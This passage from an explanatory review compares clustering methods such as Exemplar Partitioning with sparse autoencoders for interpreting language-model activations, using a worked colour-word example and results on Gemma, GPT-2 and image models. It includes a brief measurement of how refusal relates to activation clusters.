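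### Why clusters record combinations

This limitation, which Rumbelow describes for Exemplar Partitioning, applies to any method that sorts whole activations by distance. Two activations are close when they share the features with the largest weights. Coarse regions therefore group activations by the feature with the largest weight, and finer regions split those groups by the next largest. In Rumbelow's example, the activation for a colour word has a large weight for the colour, a smaller one for the language of the sentence and the smallest for the word's grammatical role.

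Suppose each activation is a weighted sum of one of 10 colours, one of 5 languages and one of 4 grammatical roles. The directions of these 19 features are at right angles to each other, and the weights are 3 for colour, 2 for language and 1 for role. Every activation then has a squared length of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The cosine between two activations is the sum of the squared weights of the features they share, divided by 14.

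| What two activations share | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Colour and language | 0.93 |
| Colour and role | 0.71 |
| Colour only | 0.64 |
| Language and role | 0.36 |
| Language only | 0.29 |
| Role only | 0.07 |

A cosine threshold of 0.6 gives 10 clusters, one per colour. A threshold of 0.9 gives 50, one for each colour in each language, and 0.95 gives all 200 combinations. No threshold gives five clusters, one per language, because any threshold loose enough to join all the French words also joins words for the same colour in different languages. Centring changes the cosines but not their order. K-means with k = 5 doesn't group the words by language either, because grouping the colours in pairs reduces the average squared distance more than grouping by language does (3.6 versus 3.2).

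So 19 directions can describe what a partition needs 200 clusters to describe. Adding a fourth attribute with six values would raise the totals to 25 directions and 1,200 clusters. French words are spread across 40 of the 200 clusters, and no cluster stands for French alone.

Peng and colleagues use an analogy to explain why combinations make poor basic units. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. They also prove that if activations are exact sums of at most K features, and the features combine in enough different ways, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly using fewer than K entries at a time.

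A partition describes each activation with one entry, so it generally can't be exact when activations combine two or more entries (K ≥ 2). The colour example is an exception only because its weights are fixed, so 200 centroids can reproduce every activation exactly. If the weights varied continuously, no finite number of centroids would be enough.

The objection depends on activations being sums of features, which Peng and colleagues note their theorem doesn't prove. SAE features can also split into narrower ones as the SAE grows. But their theory predicts that the broad features should return in even larger SAEs, and they found cases where this happened. An SAE can then represent broad and narrow categories at once, which a single partition can't. For word prefixes, places and species, SAEs recovered both kinds of category best at one of the two largest sizes tested, about 65,000 and 131,000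 features.

### Colour words in Gemma

Rumbelow tested the idea on Gemma-2-2B with 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red". Each prompt had a number, a background colour in brackets and a different final colour, with both colours drawn from red, blue and yellow. Rumbelow clustered the final token's activations at layer 12 using several thresholds, then used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to compare the resulting regions with the final colours and with the six ordered colour pairs.

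| Regions | ARI with final colour | ARI with colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The three coarse regions match the final colours exactly, and the seven finer ones match the colour pairs almost exactly. No region corresponds to a background colour alone. For instance, prompts with blue in brackets fall into two regions, one for "(blue) red" and one for "(blue) yellow".

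In a second version with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in the background. The coarse dictionary had one region for red and one for blue. The finer one split each region by background colour, so yellow affected the boundaries but never had its own region.

The experiment shows the predicted pattern in real activations, but under favourable conditions. The activation comes from the final colour word, so we would expect that colour to dominate. Rumbelow also knew the colour pairs and could see that seven regions matched them best. A researcher without those labels would have no obvious reason to prefer seven regions to 29, where the clusters have probably begun to split by number.

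Rumbelow's work on refusal suggests a similar pattern in more natural text. The tuned Llama complied with 78 of the harmful requests, but 75 of these fell in regions that contained only harmful requests. Gemma complied with 34, of which 32 fell in such regions. In 39 of Llama's 91 harmful regions and 14 of Gemma's 37, the model didn't refuse every request. The regions therefore separate harmful requests from harmless ones much better than they separate refused requests from answered ones. A refusal feature with a small weight would explain this. But later layers might also determine whether the model refuses, in which case no clustering of these activations could show which requests it will refuse.

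### One happiness or two

In a forum discussion of Exemplar Partitioning, Tyagi proposed that a concept's cluster should contain every activation that expresses the concept and no others. Tyagi worried that one cluster might capture happiness together with yellow and sunshine, while another captured happiness together with delicious and tasty. Each cluster could distinguish happiness from sadness without containing all the happy activations. AxBench wouldn't reveal this problem, because it tests only the best cluster for each concept.

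The reply was that the model might have two representations of happiness. If so, merging them would make the result look more sensible to people but describe the model less accurately. Tyagi agreed that this was possible, but argued that a method can favour sparsity without imposing human categories. Sparsity requires only that each input use few features, whatever those features are.

Both explanations predict the same two regions, so inspecting the regions can't settle the disagreement, but an intervention might. A researcher could take the average activation for happy texts about sunshine, subtract the average for sad texts about sunshine, and add the difference to activations from texts about food. If the model then wrote more happily about food, the two regions would probably share a happiness component that the partition had hidden. If adding the difference made the model write more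 happily only about sunshine, separate representations would be more likely.

Tyagi also suggested spacing exemplars further apart, so that each activation would be close to at most one. An activation would still join a region if it was within the threshold θ of that region's exemplar, but it could start a new region only if it was more than kθ from every existing exemplar, for some k greater than 1. The method would skip activations in between while building the dictionary.

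This requires a larger k than Tyagi's condition implies. On a line with θ = 1 and k = 1.5, exemplars could lie at 0 and 1.6, and an activation at 0.8 would be within θ of both. A k of 2 is enough for distances that obey the triangle inequality, but 1 minus cosine can require a k of nearly 4. Spreading out the exemplars also wouldn't put the happy activations back in one cluster, because the heaviest features would still determine which activations are close.

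### What one region per activation loses

Rumbelow measured the loss of information by training linear classifiers to predict properties of texts, such as their sentiment, news topic or programming language. One classifier used the average of a text's activations, and another used only the fraction of the text's tokens in each region. The table compares their accuracy at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Regions | Accuracy relative to full activations |
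|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because even guessing gets some answers right. With 203 regions, the classifier scored 0.786, compared with 0.959 for the full activations. If half the texts in each task have the property, guessing would score 0.5, and the 203 regions would keep 62% of the full activations' improvement over guessing. With 20,295 regions, they would keep about 80%.

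A classifier trained to recognise French can learn from its labels to add up the 40 clusters of French colour words. Good accuracy therefore shows that the regions preserve information about a concept, even if no single region represents it. When Rumbelow restricted each classifier to one number, the best region scored 0.641 and the best single coordinate of the activations scored 0.652. A single coordinate is a weak baseline, since it rarely corresponds to a concept.

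Editing is harder than prediction. RAVEL, a benchmark for editing facts inside a model, tests whether a method can change one attribute of something while preserving the others. With the 203-region dictionary, Rumbelow's method scored at most 0.06 for changing the intended attribute and 0.53 for preserving the others. We would expect these scores if each region combines several attributes, but 203 regions for all kinds of text may be too few to distinguish the relevant facts.

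If regions are combinations, they should also match SAE features poorly. In Rumbelow's comparison of highest-scoring tokens, at most about a fifth of the regions strongly matched an SAE feature. An even smaller share of SAE features strongly matched a region, 0.3% with 203 regions and 6.7% with 20,295.

A poor match can occur even when neither method has missed a concept. Suppose an SAE feature responds equally to all French colour words, while a region contains one of the 40 French combinations. If the feature's top 100 tokens are spread evenly over the combinations, only two or three will be in the region's top 100, for an F1 of about 0.03. Yet every token in the region activates the feature. Measuring the share of a region's tokens that activate each feature would distinguish this case from a real disagreement.

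As on AxBench, the scoring ignored the regions' boundaries, so the test doesn't measure how much the tokens in a region overlap with the tokens that activate an SAE feature.

### Distances, offsets and neighbourhoods

Keeping more than the nearest region recovers some of the lost information. In the colour-word experiment with three regions, the nearest region matched the final colour, the second-nearest matched the background colour and the farthest matched the absent colour. But this worked because every background colour was also the final colour in other prompts, and so had its own region. In the version where yellow appeared only in the background, the coarse dictionary had no yellow region.

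Light features without regions of their own are harder to identify from a short list of the nearest prototypes. In the example with 200 combinations, the 20 prototypes nearest to any activation all share its colour. A researcher could also identify the language from the distances to all 200, but only if they already knew which prototypes to compare.

The soft assignments in the mixture model of Shafran and colleagues add little, because nearly all the weight goes to one region. The local offsets are more useful, because a mixture could have one region per colour and use directions within each region for language and role. Five languages need four directions to describe how they vary around their average, and four roles need three. Ten regions would therefore need 80 vectors (a centroid and seven directions each), far fewer than the 200 clusters needed to have one for each combination of colour,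 language and role. However, the mixture learns the directions for French separately in every region, without linking them.

Shafran and colleagues also suggest that a concept can span several neighbouring regions. They link each region to those with the nearest centroids and follow the links outward from a chosen region, which is how they found the group of regions for different emotions. Of the regions they tested, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, 36% with at least two and 20% with all three. On average, 39% of a region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. A comparison with randomly chosen regions would show how much of this overlap in themes comes from nearness.

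Neighbourhoods could reunite a broad concept that the partition has divided too finely. They help less with light features, because the features that determine which activations are close also determine which regions are close. In the colour example, the regions near "French, red, adjective" are other regions for red, so the 40 French regions are spread across ten neighbourhoods, one for each colour.

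### A separate partition for each attribute

If colour, language and role occupy separate parts of activation space, a researcher could cluster each part separately. The example would then need 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 clusters, and each activation would belong to three of them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) proposes a way to find such parts without labelled data.

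One method starts from groups of mutually exclusive features. The previous token can't be both "the" and "a", for example, so the features for these tokens belong to one group. If each group has its own subspace, an activation contains at most one feature in each subspace. The method rotates the activation space and divides the new coordinates into blocks. It chooses the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block, and merges blocks that carry much of the same information.

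Nearest-neighbour distances are useful here because a block that contains only colour has few distinct positions, so most activations have a very close neighbour. A block that mixes colour with language has many more positions, so the neighbours are farther away. In an artificial test, Huang and Hahn compressed 40 features from two exclusive groups into 12 dimensions, and the method separated the groups almost perfectly.

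For GPT-2 Small, they used tasks where earlier research had identified the information the model relies on. They swapped one block at a time between two inputs and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks. On a scale where 0 means an even spread and values near 1 mean concentration in one block, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for random blocks. This supports the idea that some attributes have their own subspaces. Features that can occur together, such as happiness and surprise, would still need separate groups.

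Clustering also does well when a researcher has already isolated one attribute. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained image classifiers that learn a vector for each broad concept, such as "contains vegetables". They then used either clustering or SAEs to find narrower concepts within those vectors, such as "contains onions", and label the training images with them. They trained new classifiers on these labels and compared the predictions with human labels they had held back. The average AUROC was 0.94 with clustering and 0.93 with SAEs for handwritten digits, 0.94 and 0.93 for simple shapes, 0.90 and 0.85 for birds, and 0.86 and 0.88 for kitchens.

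The two methods therefore recovered narrower concepts about equally well. The comparison isn't exact, because Hill and colleagues matched clusters and SAE features to the human labels by different rules. Exclusive clusters suit digits better than kitchens, since a digit can't be both a 6 and a 7 but a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots. Of these four cases, clustering scored lower only on kitchens, although the difference was within the variation between runs.

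Clustering did much worse in a test that sorted whole activations. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compared 16,384 k-means clusters with an SAE of the same size. Both were tested on activations from DINOv3, an image model, for photographs in which people had labelled every object.

| Measure | K-means | SAE |
|---|---|---|
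| Purity of the 16 highest-scoring patches | 0.795 | 0.748 |
| Average precision across object classes | 0.031 | 0.224 |
| Share of classes with a good match | 0.026 | 0.264 |

A class has a good match here if its best cluster or feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. The k-means clusters were slightly purer than the SAE features, but each covered little of its class, which is the problem Tyagi described. If a cluster contained one in 40 of the patches that show people and nothing else, it would have perfect purity but an average precision of about 0.03. With fewer clusters, each might cover more of its class, but Beattie and colleagues tested k-means with only one number of clusters.

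### Concepts as overlapping sets

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. The inputs that activate an SAE feature also form a set. These sets can overlap, so "rouge" can belong to the sets for red, French and adjective at once. In the colour example, the intersections of 19 sets produce all 200 combinations. Clusters never overlap, so a researcher can build broader concepts only by joining them, as with the 40 clusters that make up French.

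Zhang and colleagues distinguish a feature that covers a concept from one that matches it. A feature covers "French" if every French word activates it, even if other words do too. It matches "French" if every French word activates it and no other words do. In a standard SAE, a single feature can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept's activations from all the others. The intersection of several features can match it under the weaker condition that no activation from outside the concept lies in the smallest convex region containing the concept's activations. In a test on photographs, the best single feature for tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 of 0.45, and an intersection of five features reached 0.77.

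Overlapping sets may still not match human concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on the first letters of tokens. For each letter, they considered the features that responded to at least 70% of the tokens starting with it, and chose the one that responded to the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen features closely matched their letter. For example, the feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and the features for many letters favoured tokens with the letter in second position.

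The SAEs also rarely preserved the relations between human concepts. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the set for "st" should lie inside the set for "s". Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 such pairs of narrow and broad concepts and found this nesting in only 0.8%. In 39% of the pairs, both concepts shared the same feature, so the SAE had merged them much as a coarse partition would.
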